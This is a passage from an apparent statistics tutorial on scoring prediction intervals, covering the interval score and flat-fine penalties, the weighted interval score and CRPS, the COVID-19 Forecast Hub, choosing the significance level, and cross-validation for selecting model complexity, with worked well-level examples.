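A request for "a 90% interval" is therefore too vague to score, because it doesn't specify which 90% interval the analyst wants. The central one is the natural choice because a score for it exists.

### A flat fine for each miss

The interval score's penalty for a miss grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval. A simpler score would use a fixed penalty λ, so it would equal the interval's width, plus λ if the outcome falls outside. This is easier to explain, and one outlier can't dominate the average.

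The trouble appears in the derivative. The expected score is now (u − l) + λ P(miss). Raising u by a little adds to the width and brings in a sliver of probability proportional to the density at u, so

∂E/∂u = 1 − λ f(u)

and the best interval ends where the density equals 1/λ. The same holds at the lower end. For a distribution with one peak, the best interval contains exactly the values whose density is above 1/λ.

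If the forecaster is uncertain enough, the density never exceeds 1/λ, and the best interval shrinks to a single point. Any wider interval would add more to the score through its width than it would save in expected penalty, so the forecaster accepts a certain penalty. For a normal distribution, this happens once the standard deviation σ reaches λ/√(2π). For smaller σ, the best interval extends σ√(2 ln(λ/(σ√(2π)))) on either side of the mean.

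If the analyst at the well sets λ = 21.2, the best interval for the sixth reading is the same 90% interval as before, 8.4 to 15.6. With this λ, the best interval shrinks to a single number for any prediction with a standard deviation above 8.4. When the noise standard deviation is 2, the fifth-degree polynomial's prediction for one year past the end of the record has a standard deviation of about 8.8. Its honest 90% interval is about 30 wide, but the flat fine makes a single number the best report.

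The simulation that Gneiting and Raftery used to introduce the interval score contains exactly this behaviour. The series follows the rule

X(t+1) = ½X(t) + ½X(t)ε(t) + ε(t)

where the ε(t) are independent standard normal draws. Given the current value, the next one is normal with mean ½X(t) and standard deviation |1 + ½X(t)|, so the noise is sometimes much larger than usual. Of the three kinds of 95% interval in the simulation, the one that was narrowest on average extends

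σ√(2 ln(7.36/σ))

on either side of the conditional mean when σ is below 7.36, and has no width at all otherwise. This is the flat-fine formula with λ = 7.36 × √(2π) = 18.45. Minimising the average width subject to 95% coverage overall, as Kabaila and He did to obtain these intervals, amounts to setting a flat fine, with the size of the fine chosen to meet the constraint.

From the formula we can work out how these intervals behave at each level of noise:

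| Noise standard deviation | Width of true 95% interval | Width of flat-fine interval | Coverage of flat-fine interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.32 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 3.92 | 4.00 | 95.4% |
| 2 | 7.84 | 6.46 | 89.4% |
| 4 | 15.68 | 8.83 | 73.1% |
| 7 | 27.44 | 4.43 | 25% |
| 8 | 31.36 | 0 | 0% |

The intervals cover too much when the noise is small and too little when it is large, but their coverage over the whole series is almost exactly 95%. Beyond a noise level of about 4.5, the intervals become narrower as the uncertainty grows, so they would mislead a user who wanted a warning of the dangerous moments.

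The scores in the 2005 report need a correction before we can use them to compare the three kinds. For a normal distribution, the central 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68σ. The intervals from the true quantiles had an average width of 4.00, and each is 3.92σ wide, so σ was 1.02 on average and the score should be about 4.77. The 2005 table has 9.55, which is twice as much. The 2004 table is the sound one, because 4.77 becomes 0.48 on that report's scale, and 0.48 is what it prints. So the 2004 report only looked inconsistent next to the doubled figures, and the average penalties of 5.55 and 6.85 calculated earlier from the 2005 scores are too large as well. Halving the 2005 scores gives:

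| Interval | Average width | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 4.00 | 0.78 | 4.78 |
| Long-run quantiles | 5.45 | 2.60 | 8.05 |
| Narrowest on average (flat fine) | 3.79 | 1.53 | 5.32 |

The order stays the same, because the correction only reduces the extra penalty of the flat-fine intervals from 1.30 to 0.75, which is still more than they save in width.

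Criteria similar to the flat fine are still in use. *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads* (Yao and Graham, 2025) reviews several methods for producing intervals. One trains a neural network on a loss that adds the mean interval width to a penalty for falling short of the target coverage. Another minimises the mean width subject to a minimum coverage. Both measure coverage as an average over all cases, so a method can meet the target by covering easy cases too often and hard ones too rarely. Neither criterion would detect this. Yao and Graham also report the interval score for their own intervals.

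### Why the argument stops at parameters

Everything above requires an outcome y that is eventually observed, such as next quarter's water level. The mean level μ is never observed, so there is no value to use for y in the formula.

For confidence intervals there is a deeper problem. In the frequentist theory behind them, μ is a fixed number and the interval is what varies from sample to sample. A 95% confidence method is one whose intervals contain μ in 95% of samples. The condition that μ should have a 2.5% probability of lying above u has no meaning in that theory, so the derivation can't get started. (Garrabrant's post has "confidence intervals" in its title, but it is about beliefs regarding questions with checkable answers, which makes them prediction intervals in the sense used here.)

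For a Bayesian, the same algebra works with the posterior density of μ in place of f, so the central credible interval has the lowest expected score. But this expectation is taken under the analyst's own posterior, and held-out data cannot directly confirm or contradict it.

In a simulation the analyst chooses μ and can therefore calculate the score. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* discusses a 2022 proposal by Hofer and Held to do this for confidence intervals, and calls it surprising that nobody had suggested it sooner. When Hofer and Held scored intervals for a proportion, the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, performed badly. For proportions not close to 0 or 1, the Wilson interval, a standard improvement on the textbook one, and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior performed best.

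Such a comparison can be informative, but it lacks the guarantee that holds for predictions. If the simulation always uses μ = 5, the best method ignores the data and reports [5, 5], which scores zero. If the simulation draws μ from some distribution, the best method is the central credible interval with that distribution as the prior. The score does not single out a valid 95% confidence interval in either case.

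The same 2025 paper goes further and assumes that no consistent score exists for useful confidence intervals. It relies partly on a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that without restrictions on the shape of the distribution, a method guaranteed to cover the mean in 95% of samples must produce intervals that include too many values to be useful. The paper suggests that we shouldn't expect to elicit intervals that don't exist. This is more a reason for doubt than a proof, and it concerns the mean of an arbitrary distribution, where the difficulty is greatest.

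Statisticians have more often graded confidence intervals with a version of the flat fine, which fails in the same way. The paper recounts a paradox that James Berger pointed out, in which a method for normal data can beat the usual Student t interval under this loss by shrinking the interval to zero length whenever the sample standard deviation is large enough. One repair is to replace the width in the loss with a function that levels off as width grows, so that a very wide interval is never penalized more than a miss. The analyst must still decide how heavily to penalize a miss relative to width, and a value that suits one sample size will not suit another. The paper therefore compares methods for samples of 2 to 20 observations by plotting coverage against length, and leaves the trade-off to the reader.

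## Choosing the significance level

The interval score is proper at every α between 0 and 1, so an analyst needs another basis for choosing α. At α = 0.5 the score evaluates the 25% and 75% quantiles of the predictive distribution, and at α = 0.05 it evaluates the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The penalty for an observation outside the interval, 2/α per unit of distance from the nearer endpoint, rises from 4 to 40 between those levels.

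The same α should set both the interval's quantiles and the penalty for misses, because that penalty makes those quantiles the best report. For a correct normal forecast, the 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68 standard deviations at α = 0.05. The 80% interval from the same forecast, scored with the same α, has a worse expected score of 6.35 standard deviations.

### What a correct normal forecast scores

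Suppose the forecast is normal with standard deviation σ, and the outcomes really do follow it. Let z be the 1 − α/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ the standard normal density. The central interval extends zσ on either side of the mean, so its width is 2zσ. The average distance by which outcomes exceed the upper end, counting zero for those that don't, is

σ ∫ (t − z) φ(t) dt = σ(φ(z) − zα/2), with t running from z to infinity.

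The lower end contributes the same amount. Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives an expected penalty of (4/α)φ(z)σ − 2zσ. The second part cancels the width, which leaves

expected score = (4/α) φ(z) σ.

The score varies from one observation to the next only through the penalty, because the width is fixed. The average squared penalty is (8/α²)((1 + z²)α/2 − zφ(z))σ², and subtracting the square of the average penalty gives the variance. In units of σ, the results per observation are:

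| α | Interval | Price of a miss | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score | Standard deviation of score | Expected misses in 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 10 | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 2.64 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 20 | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 | 3.44 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 40 | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 | 4.49 | 2.5 |

The expected score rises as α falls, although the forecast is the same in every row. An average score of 3 at α = 0.5 and one of 4 at α = 0.05 therefore don't show which intervals are better. Multiplying each score by α/2, as some software does, doesn't make scores comparable across α either. It turns the four expected scores into 0.64, 0.35, 0.21 and 0.12, so they now fall as α falls. An analyst can compare models only at the same α, and can't choose α by looking for the lowest score.

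### Few misses or shallow ones

At α = 0.05, a miss adds 15σ to the total score on average. With fifty held-out points, one extra miss of that size raises the average score by 0.30σ, or about 6%. At α = 0.5, a miss adds only 2.4σ on average, and one extra miss raises the average score by about 2%. Even when the 95% intervals are correct, fifty points will contain no misses about 8% of the time. The average score is then just the average width, so a model whose intervals are too narrow will score better than the correct model if it also has no misses.

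With a large α, the evidence comes from many small misses, but the score does not test the predicted tails. A normal distribution and a scaled Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom can have the same 50% interval, ±0.67, and so always get the same score at α = 0.5, even though their 95% intervals are ±1.96 and ±2.81.

For less extreme faults, we can work out how many held-out points each level needs. Take a correct normal forecast and a faulty rival, and score both on the same independent observations. The table shows roughly how many observations it takes before the expected difference between their average scores is twice its standard error:

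| Fault in the rival | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre wrong by half a standard deviation | 70 | 90 | 130 | 200 |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 480 | 270 | 260 | 280 |

The 50% interval is best for detecting a misplaced centre, since many observations fall near its ends, but it is the worst of the four at detecting a spread that is too small. For that purpose, the 95% interval is no better than the 80% or 90% interval, because its larger penalties also add noise. Even at the best level, detecting a 20% error in the spread takes a few hundred points, far more than the forty readings from the well. With forty readings, the score can rule out badly wrong models but often can't distinguish similar ones.

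### Picking a level

The best reason to choose a particular α is that a decision depends on the corresponding quantiles. *The M4 forecasting competition* (2019), by Fry and Brundage, who work on forecasting at Google, gives an example. They build data-centre capacity to cover the 95th or a higher percentile of forecast demand, and for some of these problems they find the upper quantiles more important than the point forecast. The 95th percentile is the upper end of a 90% interval, for which α = 0.1.

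The costs of the decision can determine the level. If a unit of unmet demand costs 19 times as much as a unit of idle capacity, the capacity with the lowest expected cost is the 95th percentile of predicted demand, because the pinball loss at that level weights misses above and below in the same ratio. If only one end of the interval matters, the analyst can score that end alone with its pinball loss. For example, someone deciding how deep to set a pump in a well needs to know how low the water might fall, but not how high it might rise.

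The number of held-out points limits how small α can be. A rough rule is to expect at least five misses, so that no single miss decides the result. This requires at least 25 points for α = 0.2, 50 for α = 0.1 and 100 for α = 0.05. The well's forty readings give eight expected misses at α = 0.2 and four at α = 0.1. An analyst who has to report 90% intervals could reasonably accept four, because the score should evaluate the interval being reported. But if nothing in the problem favours 90%, α = 0.2 is the safer choice. A smaller α also needs more posterior draws.

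The analyst should fix α before seeing any scores, because two models can rank differently at different levels. In a five-point example in a later section, changing α alone changes the chosen model. Anyone who computes the scores at four levels and then picks one has four chances to find a result they like, and the reported score then misrepresents how firmly the data support the chosen model. The analyst can still publish scores at the other levels as a supplement, as long as they state which level they chose in advance.

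### Several levels at once

An analyst with no single decision in mind can score intervals at several significance levels together, but must choose how to weight them. A weighted sum of proper scores is itself proper because the honest report minimises every term, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) notes when combining interval scores.

The usual answer is the weighted interval score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for K central intervals with levels α₁ to α_K and a predictive median m:

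WIS = (1/(K + ½)) × (w₀|y − m| + Σ w_k IS_k)

where IS_k is the interval score at level α_k. Any non-negative weights keep the score proper. The standard choice is w_k = α_k/2 and w₀ = ½. The weight α/2 cancels the price 2/α, so each interval contributes α/2 times its width plus the plain distance from the observation to the interval. A miss by one unit then costs the same at every level.

Suppose the flat well's sixth reading is 14.0. Its forecast has a median of 12.0, and the analyst scores the 50% and 90% intervals:

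| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 50% interval, 10.5 to 13.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% interval, 8.4 to 15.6 | 7.2 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.61, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 1.04. The 90% interval has the largest unweighted score but contributes the least to the total.

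These weights link the score to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for a whole predictive distribution. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, the CRPS is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

over all x. It measures how far F lies from a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it is the absolute error.

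The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels between 0 and 1. An interval score multiplied by α/2 is the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends, and half the distance to the median is the pinball loss at level 0.5. So the weighted interval score is twice the average pinball loss over the 2K + 1 reported quantiles. As the analyst adds evenly spaced levels, this average approaches the CRPS. An earlier version of the article, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), gives the algebra in an appendix. Its formula for the weighted score divides by K + 1 and gives the median twice the weight, so its values differ slightly from those of the published version.

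For the well, the exact CRPS at 14.0 is 1.19, while two intervals and the median give 1.04. For a correct normal forecast, the CRPS averages 0.564σ, and the weighted score from the 99 percentiles averages about 0.57σ.

The notation is easy to get wrong. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, but its printed formula applies the weight α/2 only to the width and leaves the penalties at 2/α. Under that formula, a forecaster asked for a 90% interval would get the best expected score by reporting a 99.5% one. The formula is probably missing a pair of brackets, which anyone writing code from it would need to restore.

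The median term is optional. The G7 study leaves it out because its point forecasts come from the International Monetary Fund, and the aim was to evaluate only the study's own intervals around those forecasts.

### How the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used it

The weighted score became widely known through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each team reported a median and eleven central intervals, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%. Earlier influenza challenges had asked for probabilities in fixed bins, which is difficult in a new epidemic because nobody knows what range of deaths the bins should cover. Quantiles avoid this problem, but they don't alone provide the density that the logarithmic score needs, so the Hub needed a score for intervals.

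Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models forecast different weeks and places, and scores tend to be lower when there are few deaths, so simple averages would have favoured models that skipped weeks with many deaths. The paper therefore compares the models in pairs, dividing one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made. A model's relative score is the geometric mean of its ratios, scaled so that a simple baseline gets 1.

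The ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, had the best relative score, 0.61. Eighteen models beat the baseline. The paper also reports coverage at two levels, which tells us more about the tails than the weighted score does:

| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative weighted interval score | Relative absolute error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
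| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 11% | 34% | 1.02 | 0.85 |

The USC model's 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes, yet it had a better weighted score than the UCSD model, whose 95% intervals came close to their stated coverage. This can happen because the weighted score depends more on accuracy near the centre than in the tails, and the USC model had better medians. For a correct normal forecast and the Hub's eleven levels, the 95% interval accounts for only 2% of the expected weighted score, compared with 14% of a plain average of the eleven interval scores. Coverage alone doesn't prove that the UCSD model had the better 95% intervals, so an official who needed those intervals would have to compare the two models' interval scores at the 95% level.

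The weighted score does penalize severely narrow intervals. The Simulator model's medians were 15% more accurate than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its weighted score was slightly worse.

Bracher and colleagues found a similar leniency when they compared scores for 26 models from the 2016/17 season of FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The weighted interval score agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. Two models with accurate centres but tails that were too light did well on both scores, but ranked very badly on the logarithmic score.

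Bracher and colleagues also construct an example in which the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score disagree. One forecast of hospital beds has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and a second has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 beds turn out to be needed, the first forecast gets the better logarithmic score, because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly less implausible. The second gets the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to the corrected values in Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022). The second forecast would have led a hospital to prepare more beds, so ranking it higher makes sense for planning. Where a single badly wrong forecast would have serious consequences, Bracher and colleagues think the logarithmic score may be the better choice.

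In the same FluSight data, one model's 80% intervals covered every observation of the season in a set of one-week-ahead forecasts, so its interval score at α = 0.2 was their average width. The weighted score still distinguished between good and bad weeks, because some of the narrower intervals missed.

### Levels used in practice

Published papers choose α mostly by convention. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025), for example, says the level is "customarily" 0.2 or 0.05 and gives no further reason.

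The M4 competition, which ran in 2018 on 100,000 time series, used 95% intervals. Rob Hyndman's report on the official guidelines, *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017), gives the level but no reason for it. The organiser, Spyros Makridakis, wrote in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that the competition asked for intervals because requiring full distributions would have excluded more than 95% of the methods. With so many series, there were plenty of misses to score even at α = 0.05, so noise was a much smaller concern than it is with fifty points.

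Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026), in *FinBench*, ask language models for an 80% interval for a stock's return later the same day, and grade it at α = 0.2. They don't say why they chose 80%, but it suits their small pilot better than 95% would. In 33 forecasts, correct 80% intervals would miss six or seven times on average, and correct 95% intervals fewer than twice. They do say that the pilot can't rank the models. Some of its figures also look wrong, since the paper reports 83% coverage for a model with only three forecasts, which is impossible.

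Other evaluations use more than one level. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of buyers' demand in an online marketplace, scores 80% and 95% intervals. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies the interval score at α = 0.2 to epidemic forecasts and also uses the weighted score with the Hub's eleven levels. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* builds its weighted score from only the median and the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals.

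The M5 competition, the successor to M4, required forecasts of nine quantiles of Walmart's sales, equivalent to a median and intervals at 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. *The M5 uncertainty competition* justifies this choice on the grounds that the nine quantiles describe the whole distribution well enough. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the pinball losses of all 99 percentiles, which gives half the weighted interval score.

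A Bayesian model can supply any of these intervals from the same posterior draws, so using more levels takes almost no extra computation. An analyst who cares about the whole distribution can compute the CRPS directly and has little reason to approximate it with a few intervals. The single-level score is most useful when the analyst will publish one interval and wants to evaluate only that interval.

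## Running the cross-validation to choose model complexity

To choose a model's complexity with the interval score, the analyst uses the score as the loss L in cross-validation. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the candidate models from simplest to most flexible.
2. Divide the data into folds that imitate the real prediction task, and use the same folds for every candidate.
3. Refit each candidate without each fold in turn, repeating every choice that depended on the observed outcomes.
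4. Compute a prediction interval for each held-out observation from that fit's posterior predictive distribution.
5. Score the intervals, average the scores for each candidate, and compare the candidates observation by observation.
6. Refit the chosen model to all the data and use that fit for new predictions.

### Listing the candidates

A polynomial's complexity is a single number, its degree, so the candidates for the well could be the polynomials of degree 0 to 5. Splines are harder to rank because their flexibility depends on both the number and the positions of their knots, the points where the pieces join. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* (2025) fixes the degree of the pieces and places the knots at evenly spaced quantiles of the observed times, so the analyst only has to choose how many knots to use.

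*Bayesian Meta-Analysis of Multiple Continuous Treatments* (2018) does much the same for drug doses. With no knots, the curve is a straight line. A single knot goes at the median dose, and two go at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. The paper suggests fitting increasingly flexible models until a leave-one-out criterion starts to rise.

That saves time, but scores don't always fall smoothly and then rise. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Multivariate Spatial Data of Any Size* (2024) fits air pollution data with different numbers of basis functions, the building blocks of the fitted surface, and grades each fit on one held-out fifth of the data:

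| Basis functions | Held-out squared error | CRPS | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 111.9 | 3.5010 | 0.4 |
| 92 | 91.3 | 3.3415 | 1.0 |
| 145 | 98.7 | 3.3391 | 2.0 |
| 198 | 72.8 | 2.8239 | 3.5 |
| 259 | 74.0 | 2.8235 | 6.3 |
| 280 | 74.0 | 2.8291 | 7.8 |

The squared error rises between 92 and 145 basis functions. An analyst who stopped there would choose 92 and miss the 20% lower error at 198. Fitting the whole list is safer unless each fit is very slow.

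The list of candidates should also include a baseline that is probably too simple. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates how fast better algorithms improve language models, runs leave-one-out cross-validation on about twenty specifications, two of which assume no algorithmic progress. For the well, the baseline is degree 0, a constant level. If the most flexible candidate gets the best score, the list needs more flexible candidates.

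### Splits that imitate the prediction task

If the analyst wants to fill gaps in the well's record, random folds imitate the task fairly well. The analyst still has to choose how many readings to leave out at a time. With six candidate models, leave-one-out needs 240 fits and ten-fold cross-validation needs 60.

Leaving out more readings also penalizes flexible models more. When a model with p coefficients is fitted to m readings, uncertainty in the coefficients adds, on average, at least p/m times the noise variance to the variance of a held-out prediction. For the fifth-degree polynomial, p/m is 0.15 with leave-one-out, 0.17 with ten folds and 0.30 with two folds. The final fit will use all forty readings, so its intervals will be closer to those from leave-one-out or ten folds than to those from two folds.

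If the aim is to find the true degree, leave-one-out can be the wrong choice. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) cites a proof by Shao (1993) that leave-one-out can fail to find the right linear model even with unlimited data. To avoid this, the share of the data left out has to approach 100% as the data set grows.

Sabanés Bové (2009) notes in *Predictive Assessment of Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that leave-one-out cross-validation with the logarithmic score is equivalent in large samples to Akaike's information criterion, which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Suppose the true trend is a line and the analyst considers adding a squared term. The extra term increases twice the log-likelihood by an amount that follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and leave-one-out picks the term when this amount exceeds the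 penalty of 2. It therefore picks the unnecessary term in 16% of data sets, however large they are. This does little harm to prediction, because with plenty of data the estimated coefficient is close to zero.

Ten folds are a sensible default, but leave-one-out is better when a shortcut makes it fast to compute. The result of ten-fold cross-validation depends somewhat on how the data are randomly divided, so averaging the results from a few different divisions is worthwhile.

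Suppose the data are grouped, with four readings from each of ten wells, and the analyst wants to predict readings at an eleventh. The wells' mean levels vary with a standard deviation of 3, and readings within a well vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst leaves out one reading, the other three from that well largely determine its mean, and the 90% interval is about 3.8 wide. For a well with no readings, the interval should be about 10.4 wide. (Both figures treat the overall mean and the two standard deviations as known.) Leaving out single readings tests only the narrow interval, so a model could badly misjudge the variation between wells and still get a good score.

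The analyst should therefore leave out one well at a time. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) also distinguishes leaving out single observations, which is valid for predicting new individuals in existing groups, from leaving out whole groups, which imitates prediction for new groups. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* splits clustered data by cluster when choosing the number of knots.

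For the forecast a year after the record ends, the analyst should train only on past readings. For example, the analyst could fit the first twenty readings and forecast the 24th, then add the 21st and forecast the 25th, and so on until the 40th has been forecast. Random folds would be misleading here because almost every held-out reading has neighbours on both sides, so they don't test the fifth-degree polynomial where it is most uncertain.

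This yields only seventeen forecasts, with fewer than two expected misses at α = 0.1. The early forecasts also use half as much data as the final model will, which puts flexible candidates at a disadvantage. Ten years of quarterly data provide little evidence about which curve forecasts best a year ahead, so the analyst has to base much of the choice on knowledge of the aquifer.

The data used for cross-validation may contain a different mix of cases from the population the model will predict. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (2022) studies this problem for survey models that adjust an unrepresentative sample to match a population. Within the sample, approximate leave-one-out log scores broadly agreed with the models' average interval scores. Across the population, two kinds of model had equally good interval scores,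 but their unadjusted leave-one-out scores differed. An analyst who knows the population's make-up can weight the held-out scores to match it. The weighted average is still proper as long as the weights don't depend on the forecasts.

### Refitting everything inside the fold

A held-out reading must not influence the fit that predicts it, even indirectly. Scaling is the easiest step to overlook. For the flat well with forty readings, if the analyst centres the data on the overall average before dividing them into ten folds, the average squared error is 0.975σ². Leaving the held-out readings out of the average gives the correct value, 1.028σ².

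Choosing predictors before cross-validation does more damage. If the analyst screens 100 unrelated rainfall series against the forty water levels, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with them by chance. Cross-validation that starts after the screening will then seem to confirm the relationship, because every held-out reading helped to select the series. To avoid this, the analyst has to repeat the screening within each fold, using only the training readings.

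The same applies to a prior whose scale the analyst tuned on the data. The analyst can instead give the scale its own prior, so that each fit estimates it from the training readings alone. Placing knots at quantiles of the dates is harmless, because it uses no outcomes and the analyst knows the dates of future predictions.

### Computing the held-out intervals

The analyst computes the interval from posterior draws as described earlier, using the fit that excluded the reading. For the logarithmic score, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, recommend averaging the model's exact density over the parameter draws instead of simulating observations. Similarly, for an interval, the analyst can average the model's cumulative distribution function over the draws and solve for the points where the average equals α/2 and 1 − α/2. This removes the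 noise that simulated observations add to the endpoints, leaving only the noise from the parameter draws.

### Judging a difference

The readings that are hard to predict are usually hard for every candidate, so the candidates' scores rise and fall together. The documentation for an R package for Bayesian modelling, inlabru's *Proper posterior prediction scores*, therefore recommends treating the scores of two models as a paired sample. For each held-out reading, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's to get a difference dᵢ. If d̄ is the average of the n differences, its standard error is approximately

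√(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

a formula that Lindgren gives for any proper score.

In the earlier comparison, the line's 90% intervals were 6 wide and missed six readings, while the fifth-degree polynomial's were 8 wide and missed three. If every miss is by 0.3 and the line misses all three readings that the polynomial misses, the line's score is lower by 2 on 37 readings and higher by 4 on the other three. The average difference is 1.55 in the line's favour, with a standard error of 0.25. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.43.

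Now suppose each of the line's six misses is by 2. The polynomial is ahead by 3.55 on average, but the standard error is 2.1. The line still scores better on 34 of the forty readings, so the polynomial's whole advantage comes from the other six.

The standard error is only approximate. The formula treats the differences as independent, but any two leave-one-out fits share 38 readings, so one odd reading can affect many of the differences. A few misses also account for most of the variation, so a sample that happens to contain no large miss will make the standard error too small. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* describes itself as the first thorough study of such uncertainty estimates in a Bayesian setting, but it covers only the logarithmic score.

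A permutation test does not require the average difference to be roughly normal. If the two models were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs at random a few thousand times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. In the example with large misses, this happens about 12% of the time. The test still treats the readings as independent.

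The size of the difference relative to its standard error varies widely between studies. *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2023) uses approximate leave-one-out scores to compare four models of how programming languages affect results in coding competitions. The best model is 14.6 standard errors ahead of the next, a lead that no reasonable correction would reverse. *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (2022) finds a gap of only about one standard error between its two models.

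When the candidates' scores are close, many analysts use the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest candidate whose average score is within one standard error of the best. *Finite Mixtures of Generalized Estimating Equations for Clustering Multivariate Correlated Outcomes* (2026) uses this rule with a cross-validated logarithmic score to choose the number of groups in a mixture model, because predictive criteria otherwise tend to select too many groups.

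It matters which standard error the analyst uses. Suppose six polynomials have these cross-validated interval scores:

| Degree | Average score | Gap to the best | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Degree 3 has the lowest score, but the rule picks degree 2 when applied to the paired gaps. Many versions of the rule, including the one for mixture models, instead use the standard error of the average score itself. If that were 1.4 for degree 3, the cut-off would be 9.7 and the rule would pick the straight line, even though the line is almost two standard errors worse than degree 3 in the paired comparison. The paired version is better because it removes the variation that all candidates share.

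The case for the simpler model is strongest when the scores are nearly tied. In the air pollution example, going from 198 to 259 basis functions improves the CRPS by about 0.01% and takes almost twice as long. *A Bayesian Magnitude-Composition Model for Tree-Size Distributions and Stand-Tables* also favors the simpler model when predictions are about equally good, as well as better agreement between Markov chains, a sign that the simulation is reliable.

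The one-standard-error rule can pass over the model with the lowest score, which is still the best single estimate of which model predicts best. The rule is also riskier beyond the data, because choosing the line in a near tie means accepting its narrow interval for year eleven. It is a reasonable default for filling gaps in the record, but an analyst making a forecast with a near tie should look at both models' intervals before discarding one.

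After choosing a model, the analyst refits it to all forty readings, repeating the scaling and any tuning. The chosen model's cross-validated score tends to be a little too good, and a later section explains why.

### When refitting is too slow

For a polynomial with normal noise and a vague prior, leave-one-out needs only one fit. Let eᵢ be the difference between reading i and the fitted curve, and let hᵢ be the parameter uncertainty h from the first section, calculated at that reading's own date. Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage. If the model has p coefficients, the held-out interval is

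yᵢ − eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) ± t × sᵢ/√(1 − hᵢ)

where sᵢ² = (Σeⱼ² − eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ))/(n − p − 1) and t is the Student quantile with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. The result is exactly what refitting would give.

Other Bayesian models need an approximation. The posterior without reading i is proportional to the full posterior divided by p(yᵢ | θ), the density that θ gives to that reading. The analyst can therefore keep the draws from a single fit and give each draw θₛ the weight

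wₛ ∝ 1/p(yᵢ | θₛ).

Draws that explain the reading well get less weight, which undoes the reading's influence.

The five readings from the flat well average 12.1. Suppose one of them is 15.0. The full fit gives a 90% interval of 8.4 to 15.6, which contains that reading. Without it, the exact interval is 7.6 to 14.95, which just misses it. Reweighting reproduces this shift by giving a draw with μ = 11 about 4.5 times the weight of a draw with μ = 13.

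To get the interval, the analyst simulates one observation from each draw, sorts the simulated values, and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest value. If the weights sum to 1, l is the value at which the running total reaches α/2, and u is the value at which it reaches 1 − α/2. The weighted draws contain less information than the same number of equally weighted ones, so the endpoints are noisier. The usual estimate of the effective number of draws is 1/Σwₛ².

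The method fails when a few draws carry almost all the weight. As *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) explains, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) smooth the largest weights to make the method more robust to weak priors and influential observations. They fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to those weights. The common rule of thumb is to distrust the result if the distribution's shape parameter, k, is above 0.7.

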